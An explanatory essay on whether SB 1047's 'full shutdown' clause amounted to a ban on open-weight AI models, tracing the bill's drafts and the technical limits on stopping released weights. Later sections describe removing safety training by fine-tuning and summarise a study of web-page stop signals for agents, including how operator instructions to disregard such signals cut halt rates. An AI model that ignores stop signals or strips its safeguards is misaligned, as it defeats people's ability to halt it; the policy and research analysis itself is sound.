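# Did SB 1047's shutdown requirement amount to a ban on open-weight AI models?

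## SB 1047, its shutdown clause and the claim about open weights

Senate Bill 1047, formally the Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act, was a 2024 California bill that would have placed safety duties on developers of the most expensive artificial intelligence models. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of their models. People came to call this requirement the "kill switch", though the bill's definition of "full shutdown" does not use that phrase.

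Critics argued that the shutdown requirement would effectively ban open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download. They said nobody can shut down a model that is already on other people's computers. So although the bill did not forbid these releases by name, in their view it would make it impossible or too risky to release such models lawfully.

### The bill and its path

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill on 7 February 2024, and three other senators signed on as coauthors. Its sponsors, the outside groups that proposed or championed it, were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice, according to the Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*. Wiener described the aim as modest. CalMatters (2024) reported that he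 wanted to write into law the safety testing that companies had already promised President Biden and other governments.

According to FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, the Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 32 votes to 1. The Assembly passed an amended version on 28 August by 48 to 16, and the Senate accepted the changes the next day by 30 to 9. Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. FastDemocracy also lists the bill as introduced, ten amended versions, and the enrolled bill of 3 September, the final text sent to the governor. The definition of "full shutdown" changed several times across these versions, so a description of the clause that was accurate in one month could be wrong in another.

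The bill split the AI industry. Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed it, according to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024), while Anthropic gave it measured support after the legislature adopted some of the company's suggested amendments. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton backed it. Meta, which at the time published the weights of its Llama models, objected partly on behalf of open development. In a statement after the final votes, which CalMatters quoted, Meta said the bill broke with California's tradition of fostering open-source innovation.

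In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill selected models by their cost and computing power, regardless of their use, and that smaller specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He mentioned neither the shutdown clause nor open release, so the veto is not evidence for or against the claim that the clause amounted to a ban on open weights.

### Weights, copies and derivatives

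An AI model of the kind the bill addressed consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, called model weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model turns inputs into useful outputs. After training, anyone with the file of weights, ordinary software and sufficiently powerful hardware can run the model.

A developer can keep that file on its own servers and let customers send requests over the internet, which lets it control who uses the model and switch the service off. If it publishes the file instead, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them, and the developer may never know. A model released this way is called an open-weight model. Most people in the 2024 debate said "open source", a looser term that can also include the code around a model, but the weights are what matter for a shutdown.

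A common way to alter a model is fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on additional data. It usually takes far less computing than the original training. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical records so that it summarizes them better.

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) applied only to "covered models", meaning those whose training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million at market prices for cloud computing. A fine-tuned version of a covered model counted as a new covered model if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could have changed the operation thresholds but not the dollar amounts. In June 2024, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) put the 10^26 threshold at roughly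 ten times the computing power used to train any existing model. The dispute was therefore about future releases rather than open-weight models already in use in mid-2024.

SB 1047 used the term "covered model derivative" for copies of a covered model that fell below the fine-tuning threshold. These included unmodified copies, copies modified by means other than fine-tuning, copies combined with other software, and copies with limited fine-tuning.

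Suppose a company trains a model using 2 × 10^26 operations, at a cost of $200 million, and then publishes the weights. The company is the developer of a covered model. If a university downloads the weights and changes nothing, its copy is a derivative. If a software firm fine-tunes its copy using 1.5 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $15 million, that version is also a derivative. But if a larger firm fine-tunes its copy using 4 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of $40 million, it has made a new covered model and takes on all the duties of a developer.

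It is less clear whether a cheap fine-tune counts as a derivative. In the June text, any fine-tuning below the threshold produced a derivative. The final text added a condition that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes a model that a hobbyist fine-tunes over a weekend, unless it counts as a copy combined with other software. The exclusion may have been a drafting mistake. Either way, it has little effect on the critics' argument, because the university's unmodified copy is plainly a derivative, and an unmodified copy is the hardest case for a developer who has to carry out a shutdown.

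### What the shutdown clause required

Under the final text, a developer needed "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown" before it began the initial training of a covered model. Full shutdown meant stopping the model's training and the operation of the model and all its derivatives, where the developer controlled them. Before training, the developer also had to write a safety and security protocol detailing the conditions under which it would carry out a shutdown. The bill did not set those conditions. It required only that a developer who shut a model down take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, such as a power grid that had come to rely on the model. Computing cluster operators, the companies that run data-centre hardware powerful enough to train a covered model, also had to be able to shut down any of their machines that a customer was using to train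 or operate models, once that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model.

### The argument in four steps

The critics' case is easiest to examine as a short chain of reasoning.

1. The law requires a developer to be able to carry out a full shutdown.
2. A full shutdown covers every copy of the model.
3. Nobody can stop the copies that other people have downloaded.
4. So a developer who releases the weights breaks the law.

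The conclusion follows only if every step before it holds for the same version of the bill. Different evidence bears on each step.

The safest part of the argument is that SB 1047 required a shutdown capability. The final text makes an exception where the safety duties would strictly conflict with a federal contract, but none for open release. Before the June amendments, a developer who could give reasonable assurance that a model lacked hazardous capabilities could claim a "limited duty exemption", which the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained freed the model from the bill's later requirements. The effect of those earlier drafts on large open-weight models therefore depends on whether such a model could have qualified.

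Whether a shutdown had to reach every copy depends on the bill's wording. The definition of full shutdown covers "all" derivatives "controlled by a developer". Critics could point to the word "all", since an unmodified download counts as a derivative. But if "controlled by a developer" excludes a copy on a stranger's computer, their argument fails regardless of what is technically possible. The June text applied that qualifier to derivatives but not to the covered model itself, and Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) treated this gap as a real source of confusion. The final amendments closed the gap but did not define "controlled", so a critic could still argue for a broad meaning, and the rest of the bill's language would be the evidence for or against it.

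The claim that nobody can stop a downloaded copy is about engineering. A developer could refute it by showing a way to disable weights on someone else's machine that the machine's owner could not simply remove. The committee wrote that its June amendments would let developers build the shutdown capability into the machines that train or run a model, rather than into the model itself. That helps with a copy in a data centre whose operator is willing or obliged to switch it off, but not with a copy on a private server that neither the developer nor a cluster operator runs.

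Even if the first three steps are granted, the conclusion does not automatically follow. The duty began before initial training, when no outside copy of the model exists. A developer could have had a full shutdown capability then and lost part of it later by publishing the weights. That loss would have broken the law only if the duty continued after training began, which the clause does not explicitly settle. No court will rule on the question, because the bill never became law. Evidence that the legislature meant the duty as a one-time condition would defeat the argument.

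The practical effect of such a ban would have depended partly on how it was enforced. According to Brookings, the final bill let the attorney general sue only once critical harm was imminent or had happened. The bill defined critical harm as mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage of specified kinds, or something of similar gravity. The enforcement section looks slightly broader than Brookings described, because it ties the large civil penalties to actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety but lists injunctions, which are court orders to do or stop doing something, without that condition. For the $200 million model in the example, the penalty for a first violation could have reached $20 million. An injunction against release might have worried an open-weight developer more, since it could have come before any harm.

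### Three different claims

People who said that SB 1047 would kill open-source AI meant at least three different things, and evidence against one of these claims may not refute the others.

The four-step argument supports the claim that a developer who publishes weights cannot comply with the shutdown clause. Of the three claims, only this one, if true, would make the clause a ban in the strict sense. It depends on the text of the clause and the technical facts about released weights.

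A second group of critics feared that a developer, or the state acting through one, could remotely delete or disable a model that other people had downloaded and built products on. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, made a similar argument in an essay against the bill, which Kohler summarized as saying that downstream developers would hesitate to build on models that somebody else could disable. According to the June committee analysis, models that the open-source community downloaded would not contain "an immutable kill switch", because the bill covered only models that developers themselves control.

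This deletion claim is hard to reconcile with the impossibility claim. If nobody can stop a downloaded copy, its user is not at risk of having it switched off, and if somebody can, compliance is possible. To hold both claims coherently, a critic has to argue that the bill left developers with a dilemma, in which they must either build a remote switch into everything they release or release nothing. That argument depends on the same disputed premise that the shutdown duty extended to other people's copies.

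The remaining claim is about deterrence. LAist's *California's big AI regulation bill* reported critics' view that companies would release fewer open tools because they feared legal liability under the bill. This argument doesn't depend on the shutdown clause. A company able to comply with that clause might still keep its weights private for fear that a jury would blame it for what a stranger did with them, and the bill's other safety duties gave it some reason for that fear. The claim is also a prediction about how cautious companies would behave, not a description of a prohibition, and it could be true of some models and false of others.

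The California Chamber of Commerce, one of the bill's main opponents, made two of the claims together in a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. It complained that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities into their models and might also be liable for downstream uses beyond their control, and that this would impede open release. The committee's amendments dealt with the shutdown complaint by narrowing the definition, but this could not resolve the liability complaint, which arose from other parts of the bill. Brookings made the same distinction in September. It said the shutdown requirement applied only to models under a developer's control, but the bill would still have made open release harder wherever a jury might find it careless to publish a dangerous model without restrictions. How much harder depends on how the bill compared with ordinary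 negligence law, which critics seldom considered and which may already have exposed a careless developer to much the same risk.

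## Whether a developer can stop a model after releasing its weights

Critics of SB 1047 said that nobody can shut down a model whose weights are public. The bill's defenders mostly replied that the clause did not require this, so neither side spent much time on whether the claim was true. It is true of a copy on a private machine whose owner does not want to cooperate, but less clearly true of the largest models, because few organizations own hardware that can run them and some of those need a contract with the developer.

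### Releasing a model and deploying it

In *What policy makers need to know about AI*, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard (2024) criticized the June 2024 draft for using the words "release" and "deploy" without defining them. He proposed defining release as giving other people a model's weights and code, and deployment as running a system that uses them, whether internally or for customers. Under these definitions, ChatGPT is a deployment, but posting a model's weights for download releases it without deploying it.

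Howard pointed out that the code for Meta's Llama 3 is under 300 lines long and consists almost entirely of multiplying and adding lists of numbers. There is nothing to shut down until somebody runs that code on the weights. He therefore thought it odd to require a shutdown capability before training, unless a company connects a half-trained model to outside systems. He proposed regulating deployment but not release.

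The distinction between release and deployment explains why shutdown gets so much harder after release, when other people deploy the model. It doesn't settle whether a law should ignore release. Howard himself wrote that there is no technical way to limit released weights to a particular group or to stop anyone from fine-tuning them. If so, publication is the developer's last chance to decide who can deploy the model, and regulators enforcing a law that covers only deployment would have to find every person who runs a copy.

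### A hosted request and a downloaded run

Customers can use Kimi K3, a large language model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, by sending requests to Moonshot's servers or by downloading the weights, which the company published in July 2026. Moonshot's ability to stop the model differs between the two.

| Step | Hosted by the developer | Downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | The developer issues an account and can cancel it | The user copies the file once; the developer can only stop later downloads from its own page |
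| Sending a request | The request goes to the developer's servers, which can reject it | The request goes to a program on the user's own machine |
| Running the model | The developer controls the machines and can switch them off | The user controls the machines |
| Returning the answer | The developer can filter or block it | Only the user sees it |
| Changing the model | The developer can replace it for everyone at once | The user keeps the old version and can alter it |

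A developer can quickly shut off a model that it hosts. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone, as the legal scholar Oren Perez recounts in *The Law of Stop* (2026). It restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July. If Anthropic had already published the weights, withdrawing the models would have ended its own service, but every downloaded copy would have kept working.

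Running a model from downloaded weights involves no contact with the developer. vLLM's *Kimi-K3* (2026), a setup guide for software that runs models, describes the steps. The user installs the software, enters a command that loads the weights into memory, and sends requests to an address on the same machine. Where a hosted service would require a secret key, the example has the word "EMPTY". The start command lets the software run code that comes with the weights, and a developer could put a licence check in that code. But the user could delete the check, because the code is ordinary text.

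The practical obstacle is size. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion weights and uses 104 billion of them for each word or piece of a word, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*. The download is 1.56 terabytes, according to the programmer Simon Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026). vLLM estimated before the release that the model would need at least 1,680 gigabytes of memory, about a hundred times what a 16-gigabyte laptop has. Its guide lists a minimum of eight Nvidia GB300 chips, or sixteen older H200 chips across two machines. Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips, according to iGeeksBlog. Moonshot's figure is probably higher because eight chips are enough to start the model but not to serve many customers.

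Most working copies of Kimi K3 are probably in data centres, where an operator could switch them off, but Moonshot does not control the copies that other companies host. Willison found that seven companies were already offering the model through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI services, when the weights came out. If Moonshot closed its own service, customers could move to another host.

Even this limit does not apply to smaller models. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, notes that free tools such as Ollama and LM Studio run compressed models on consumer hardware, where no cloud company can see them. Hardware also becomes less of a barrier over time. Gomes cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the cost of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell more than 280-fold in under two years.

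### What a developer can still do after release

A developer can send legal notices to sites that host copies. Meta tried this in 2023 with LLaMA, a family of language models it had offered only to approved researchers under a non-commercial licence. In early March, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, somebody posted a download link on the message board 4chan. The link led to a torrent, in which downloaders share pieces of a file with one another, so there was no central server to shut down.

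Meta responded quickly. Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported the following week that the company appeared to be filing takedown requests and that one user's page on GitHub, a site for sharing software, was offline. On 20 March, an agent for Meta sent GitHub a *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), asking it to act against a project called llama-dl. GitHub applied the notice to 403 projects, consisting of llama-dl and the copies other users had made of it. GitHub included the copies because Meta's agent had looked at a sample and believed that all or most infringed in the same way.

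A DMCA takedown notice to GitHub doesn't remove copies shared by torrent, and the material may later return to GitHub. Under GitHub's *Guide to Submitting a DMCA Counter Notice*, a user can dispute a takedown, and GitHub restores the material after 10 to 14 days unless the copyright owner goes to court. In June 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive on behalf of the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law (2023). They described LLaMA as available to anyone, anywhere, and warned that open models "will always be available to bad actors" after their release.

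Meta was in a better legal position than most open-weight developers would be, because it had never given the public permission to copy LLaMA. A company that releases a model on purpose usually gives that permission. Moonshot AI's *Modified MIT License* (2025), which covered the earlier Kimi K2, lets anyone use, copy, modify and distribute the model. A developer that has granted those rights has little basis for telling a website to remove a copy.

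A developer that has released a model's weights can still take down its own page for the model. In late August 2024, the company Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5, a widely used image generator, from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing AI models. Stanford researchers had identified the model as a popular tool for making explicit images, and one of them wanted distributors to withdraw models that could produce images of child abuse. But Runway called the removal a "planned deprecation" of models it no longer maintained, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*.

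After Runway removed Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face, a community account had a copy up there by 7 September. Hugging Face's *SD v1.5 community* page later showed 2.36 million downloads. Another user, ZXC172, posted an archive copy in *Stable Diffusion v1.5* and explained that Runway had taken down the original. The removal did cause some inconvenience. In 2025 aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked for help because the old address no longer worked, and somebody replied with the address of a copy. Runway never described the removal as a recall, so the episode shows only that a developer achieves little by deleting its own page.

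In May 2025, the model-sharing site Civitai announced a ban on image models that imitate real people, after pressure from payment companies. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organized to save the models before they disappeared and moved more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. Civitai's short warning to uploaders helped them do this, but removing the models without warning would still not have deleted the copies people already had.

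Licences give a developer more influence over businesses than over individuals. Willison reports that Kimi K3 has stricter terms than its predecessor. Under them, a company that sells access to models and takes in more than $20 million over twelve months needs a separate agreement with Moonshot. Moonshot could refuse or end that agreement, and a large host with lawyers and customers would probably comply. Interconnected's *Kimi's Tightrope* argues that these contracts also give the US government some control over the model, since sanctions against Moonshot would make it unlawful for American hosts to do business with it. However, the model still works for anyone who ignores the licence.

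The developer can also ask cloud companies for help. Databricks, which sells hosted access to Kimi models, reserves the right to cut off a customer immediately if it suspects a breach of its terms. The customer then can't use the copy Databricks runs, but can still go to another host or download the weights. SB 1047 would also have given computing cluster operators their own shutdown duty, but the developer does not hold a cloud company's power to stop a machine.

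### Stops built into chips

In June 2024, the Assembly's privacy committee suggested that hardware might contain a reliable shutdown switch if the model file cannot. Researchers have worked out several designs, most of them for enforcing export controls or limiting large training runs.

The basic design is offline licensing. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a version in which a cryptographic key lets a chip do a fixed amount of computation, after which the chip shuts down or slows until its owner gets a new key. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) estimated that some existing chips could support this within a year through changes to their firmware, the basic software built into a device. The chips would need three fairly common features: a check that firmware is genuine, a block on reinstalling older firmware, and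 secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Someone with physical access could still defeat the system, though perhaps not cheaply across thousands of chips.

More than a year later, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) still described licensing as a feature manufacturers would have to add to future hardware, probably under a legal mandate. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposed spreading thousands of security blocks throughout each chip so that an attacker could not remove the license check by disabling a few of them. It also acknowledged that new hardware takes years to design and manufacture, and even longer to replace what people already own.

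Even a chip licence that worked perfectly would be a poor fit for SB 1047. A regulator or other licence provider would issue the keys, so a model's developer could not use the licence to shut the model down. The basic design also counts operations without identifying which model is running them. To stop one released model, the provider would have to withhold keys from any chip running it, which would also stop everything else on that chip.

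A computing allowance designed to limit large training runs would also leave room for extensive use of a downloaded model. Suppose a training run of 10^26 operations, spread over 10,000 chips, would just use up the allowance, which gives each chip 10^22 operations. Running Kimi K3 takes roughly 2 × 10^11 operations per token (a word or piece of a word), by the usual estimate of two operations per active weight. Eight chips could therefore produce about 400 billion tokens before they needed new keys. An allowance small enough to interrupt ordinary use of the model would force every legitimate chip owner to renew their keys constantly.

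Gomes favours a more selective approach called attestation, in which the chip produces evidence of what it is running. Attestation could in principle single out one model, but it would need cooperation between countries and a solution for the chips already in use, which Gomes counts among the main obstacles.

### Safeguards meant to survive modification

A developer might instead train the model itself to stop, for instance by refusing to work after a certain signal. But whoever holds the weights can retrain them. Howard's example was Dolphin, a modified version of the Chinese model Qwen 2 that, unlike the original, did not repeat the Chinese government's position on Taiwan and Xinjiang. The additional training took about 0.03% as long as the original training. There is no obvious reason why a trained response to a stop signal would be harder to remove than other trained behaviour.

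Researchers have tried to make some safeguards last longer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) removed dangerous material from the training data so that the model never learned it, instead of teaching a finished model to refuse. The resulting models appeared to withstand a larger amount of hostile fine-tuning than any earlier published work had tested on language models with over a billion weights. The comparison is rough because those studies used different models, data and settings.

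It is also hard to know how far such results generalize, because each group chose its own attacks and measures. To make results comparable, *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 open-weight models, including some with special defences, against nine kinds of tampering. Gomes cites a 2025 finding by the UK AI Security Institute that protections against tampering are still insufficient. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) likewise concludes that users can get around the safeguards built into open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released.

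Even if the method in *Deep Ignorance* worked completely, it would not satisfy a shutdown requirement. A model that never learned about dangerous biology is safer to publish and less likely to need shutting down, but its developer still has no way to stop users from running it.

### Signals from outside

The remaining idea is to stop a model without touching its weights or hardware. An AI agent, a model that carries out tasks in several steps, reads web pages and other outside text as it works, so a website could include text that makes the agent halt. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2026) introduces a test called KILLBENCH to measure how well this works.

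Researchers gave web-browsing agents 550 harmful requests in eight categories, such as harassment and collecting personal data. They put a stop signal in the second page each agent opened and counted how often the agent halted immediately. They left out runs in which the agent refused before reaching the signal, because the signal could not have caused those refusals. They also ran OpenAI's GPT-5.2 on 250 harmless tasks with the same signals.

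| Signal in the web page | Average halt rate on harmful tasks | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | not applicable | 78.7% |
| Text optimized to make the task seem illegitimate | 47.1% | 22.0% |
| Handwritten command to stop | 46.3% | 0.8% |
| Legal warning | 22.6% | 1.6% |
| Machine-generated string of characters | 3.7% | 48.4% |

The best single result came from the optimized text, which halted an agent 98.1% of the time when the agent used xAI's Grok-4.3 and could interpret images. But success depended heavily on the model. The average rate across all four signals was 46.2% for GPT-5.2 and 8.9% for Google's open-weight Gemma 4. The signals that worked best on harmful tasks also disrupted most harmless ones, so a website that used them would block legitimate agents too.

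The most relevant test for released weights used a version of the open-weight model Qwen with its safety training removed. The optimized text still halted 39.5% of its runs, while the legal warning halted 0.2%. Anyone who runs a downloaded model writes its instructions, so they can tell it in advance to disregard stop messages. On a text-only Grok agent, such instructions cut the share of runs that the optimized text halted from 71.3% to 31.1%.

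These figures also come from favourable conditions. Every agent that reached the second page received the signal, whereas a real one might never open that page. Lee and colleagues ran each combination only once, and they did not measure whether halting prevented the harm. More importantly for SB 1047, the signal interrupts only one task on one website. The website's owner, not the model's developer, controls the signal, and the user can restart the agent a minute later.

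### What "capability to shut down" can mean for public weights

As of late 2026, no developer can reliably stop a copy of its model on someone else's machine against that person's wishes. Critics were right about this in 2024, and research since then has not changed that.

Before a developer publishes a model's weights, it can shut the model down completely by ending the training run, closing its own service and deleting every copy it holds. It can keep this option for a while by offering the model only as a hosted service at first and publishing the weights once it has seen how people use the model, but it permanently loses the option when it publishes them.

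After releasing a model's weights, a developer can still shut down the copies it runs itself, as easily as any other company can. It can also press large hosts to stop hosting the model, with uneven results, but it cannot guarantee that every copy will be shut down. Whether a company could have published the weights of a covered model and still complied with the shutdown clause depends on which of these the bill required.

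## How the definition of "full shutdown" changed from February to September 2024

Taken literally, Senator Wiener's first draft required developers to be able to shut down every copy of a model in private hands, while the final text covered only copies that the developer controlled. Before passing the bill, the legislature also removed an exemption that would have freed some open-weight models from the shutdown requirement.

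LegiScan's *Bill Texts: CA SB1047* lists twelve versions of the bill, and the definition changed three times across them.

| Version (2024) | What a full shutdown had to stop | Exemption from the duty |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February, 20 March, 8 April | The model, its copies and its derivatives, on devices in the custody, control or possession of "a person" | Positive safety determination |
| 16 April, 30 April, 16 May | The same | The same exemption, renamed the limited duty exemption |
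| 5 June | The same, but only on devices of the original developer or a computing cluster operator, and not copies under standard open licences | Limited duty exemption, with an easier test |
| 20 June | "Any of" these: training, a covered model, and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | None |
| 22 August, 3 September | "All of" these: training, a covered model "controlled by a developer", and derivatives "controlled by a developer" | None |

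Amended versions also appeared on 3 July and 19 August. The definition last changed after 20 June and no later than 22 August.

### February to May: the devices of "a person"

As Wiener introduced it, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a full shutdown as stopping a covered model, "including all copies and derivative models", on all computers and storage devices in the custody, control or possession of "a person". This included machines that somebody else provided remotely by agreement.

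The bill defined a person as any individual, company or other nongovernmental body. That included a student who downloaded a model onto a laptop, so the literal reading required the developer to have a way to stop the student's copy, which no developer had. This version fits the critics' argument best.

A narrower reading is that "a person" means whoever carries out the shutdown, so a developer has to stop only what is on its own machines. This reading fits the phrase "custody, control, or possession" better, because every private computer is in somebody's possession and the phrase would have almost no effect if the definition covered everyone's devices. But a company deciding whether to publish a model worth $100 million would not have wanted to rely on that inference.

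The spring amendments did not fix the problem. The California Legislature left the definition unchanged in the 8 April and 16 April versions. The 5 June version marks the words "a person" as deleted, so they were still in the definition in mid-May.

Three other features of the early drafts made the shutdown duty broader than it later became:

- The duty applied to more models. A model was covered if it took more than 10^26 operations to train, or if it performed about as well as a 2024 model of that size. There was no minimum cost. As training methods improved, much cheaper models would have reached the same performance, and their developers would have needed a shutdown capability too.
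- A copy remained a derivative however much other people retrained it. Only an "entirely independently trained" model fell outside the definition. On the literal reading, the original developer therefore had to be able to stop versions that others had changed beyond recognition.
- The duty clearly continued after training began. A developer had to meet it before training "and until" the model qualified for an exemption. Under the final text, a developer could argue that it needed the shutdown capability only at the start, but the "until" ruled that argument out in the early drafts.

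### The limited duty exemption

Until June, a developer could avoid the shutdown duty by showing that its model was not dangerous. The February draft called this showing a "positive safety determination" and required every developer to consider whether it could make one. On 16 April, the legislature renamed it the "limited duty exemption" and made it optional for developers to assess before training whether they qualified.

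The test was whether the model had, or might come close to having, a "hazardous capability", meaning an ability that would make a critical harm significantly easier to cause. The developer had to leave a reasonable margin for safety and account for later modifications. An ability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out.

A developer could claim the exemption before or after training. Before training, it could compare the planned model with either a smaller model that plainly lacked hazardous capabilities or another covered model that already had the exemption. The planned model had to score lower than the existing model on all relevant benchmarks. By 8 April, the bill also required that the planned model's general capability not exceed the existing model's. A developer that had not claimed the exemption before training had to test the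 finished model and could claim it then.

The comparison would have been little help to the first company to train a covered model, because a model larger than any before it would normally beat smaller ones on at least some benchmarks. That company would have had to build a shutdown capability, train the model and then test it. If the tests showed no hazardous capability, the company could have claimed the exemption, which would have ended the shutdown duty. It could then have published the weights without breaking the shutdown clause, however "a person" was interpreted.

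The exemption therefore greatly limited the critics' argument in the early drafts. The shutdown clause could conflict with open release only for models whose developers could not rule out a hazardous capability. Some of these models could not have been released anyway, because the same drafts required developers not to put a covered model into public use while an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. The shutdown clause added a separate obstacle only for the rest, whose remaining risk was not unreasonable.

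No covered model existed yet, so it is hard to know how many would have qualified. The original standard required a developer to "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability, which might have been difficult for a general-purpose model that thousands of people could retrain. On 5 June, the legislature relaxed this to "reasonable assurance" and specified that the phrase did not mean full or practical certainty.

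Claiming the exemption also carried legal risk. The developer had to certify its reasons under penalty of perjury. From 8 April at the latest, a developer that made an honest mistake in claiming the exemption before training was protected if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it met the other duties. A company that published weights immediately after training might be unable to meet that second condition. By 5 June, an unreasonable claim gave no protection, and a claim could be unreasonable if the developer had ignored a risk that another company had found in a comparable model. A cautious developer might therefore have kept its weights private even if it thought its model qualified.

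### 5 June: the developer's machines and the licence exclusion

The 5 June amendments replaced "a person" with "a nonderivative model developer" or anyone running a computing cluster. A full shutdown now meant stopping the model and its copies on devices that either of them held or controlled. A nonderivative model developer was the company that developed the original model, as opposed to someone who had adapted it. The definition included cluster operators because they had their own duty to be able to carry out a full shutdown in an emergency.

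This change removed most of the problem for open-weight developers. A copy downloaded to a student's laptop was outside the definition because the laptop belonged to neither the developer nor a cluster operator, but a copy running in a large data centre was still covered because a cluster operator owned the machine.

A second new paragraph excluded a covered model from the shutdown definition if the user had obtained access under a licence that was "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis" and not separately negotiated. An ordinary open licence fits this description because anyone who accepts the terms may use the model, without the developer's approval or any negotiation. A copy held under such a licence fell outside the definition even on a cluster operator's machines.

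The exclusion would not have covered every copy of a model with public weights. Moonshot requires large hosts of Kimi K3 to negotiate a separate agreement. If one of them ran the model on a computing cluster under that agreement, its copy would not have qualified, although an ordinary user's copy on the same cluster would have. The exclusion also would not have applied to Meta's original LLaMA programme, because Meta chose which researchers received the weights.

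Other changes on 5 June also narrowed the duty. The legislature added the $100 million minimum training cost and dropped the performance test, which removed cheaper models from the bill. A copy fine-tuned with more than 25% of the computing power used in the original training no longer counted as a derivative. Developers had to report safety incidents only for the original model and for derivatives in their own custody, control or possession.

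In a letter quoted by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce called the exclusions "unnecessarily difficult to interpret" and "altogether insufficient". As the committee reproduced it, the letter misquoted the new paragraph, describing a licence "not created by the licensor" where the bill had "not granted by the licensor on a discretionary basis". The misquoted version makes little sense, since a licensor ordinarily creates its own licence. The actual wording was clearer, but the Chamber's complaint about readability was fair because the wording contained a string of negatives.

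### 20 June: a shorter definition and no exemption

The committee took up the bill on 18 June and proposed a rewrite, which led to the 20 June version. In its analysis, the committee acknowledged that the shutdown requirement had caused "constant consternation" among open-source developers. The new definition of full shutdown was stopping "any of the following" three items. The first was training, the second was simply "a covered model", and the third was every derivative "controlled by a developer".

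The committee said the change was meant to provide a simpler, clearer definition that would let developers build the shutdown capability into hardware rather than the model itself, and to exclude derivatives outside the developer's control.

The remark about hardware answered the Chamber's complaint that developers would have to build shutdown capabilities "into their models". But the earlier definitions had not required this either. They described stopping a model on computers and storage devices, which a developer could do by switching off the machines. The rewrite did add a requirement that developers be able to halt a training run, which they would naturally do through the hardware. The earlier definitions covered only the model's operation.

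The committee's rewrite removed the licence exclusion and relied instead on the words "controlled by a developer". This helped in some cases because whether a copy counted no longer depended on how its user had obtained it. A leaked copy, or one held under a negotiated contract, could now fall outside the definition if the developer did not control it. But the bill lost the only part of its shutdown definition that dealt specifically with openly licensed copies.

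The rewrite also created a new uncertainty, because "controlled by a developer" applied to derivatives but not to "a covered model". The committee may not have noticed the gap, since its summary described the duty as applying to models that developers "themselves control", without distinguishing originals from copies. It had also just rewritten the definition of a derivative to list an unmodified copy first. If every download is a derivative, "a covered model" naturally means the developer's original, and a qualifier there could seem unnecessary. A critic could reply that a download has the same weights as the original and is therefore the same covered model.

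The committee had rewritten the definition of a derivative for a different reason. Copies had counted as derivatives, which were exempt from most of the bill, and the committee worried that a company could train a model, copy it to other machines and claim that the safety duties didn't apply to the copy. It closed this loophole by making developers responsible for both covered models and derivatives, which made it important to specify which derivatives the shutdown duty covered.

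"Controlled by a developer" probably expressed the 5 June idea in fewer words. In the section on reporting safety incidents, the committee replaced "within the custody, control, or possession of the developer" with "controlled by the developer" and gave no sign that it meant to change the scope of that duty. The committee also narrowed the meaning of "developer" from anyone who created, owned or had responsibility for a model to whoever carried out the initial training or a large enough fine-tune. Under the new definition, someone who only downloaded and ran the model was clearly not its developer.

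The same amendments abolished the limited duty exemption. The committee again started from a complaint by the Chamber, which called the exemption a "catch-22" because, it said, a developer had to show that a model was safe before training it but could not test the model until it was trained. The complaint was overstated, since a developer without the exemption could still train its model if it met the other duties, including the shutdown duty, and could claim the exemption after testing. But the Chamber was right that it made little sense to assess a model before it existed.

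The Chamber called the exemption unworkable in its letter, but abolishing it left developers with more duties than before. The committee went further than the Chamber's complaint required because the bill was based on the idea that models above a certain size were inherently risky, and the committee saw little sense in exempting some of them from every requirement.

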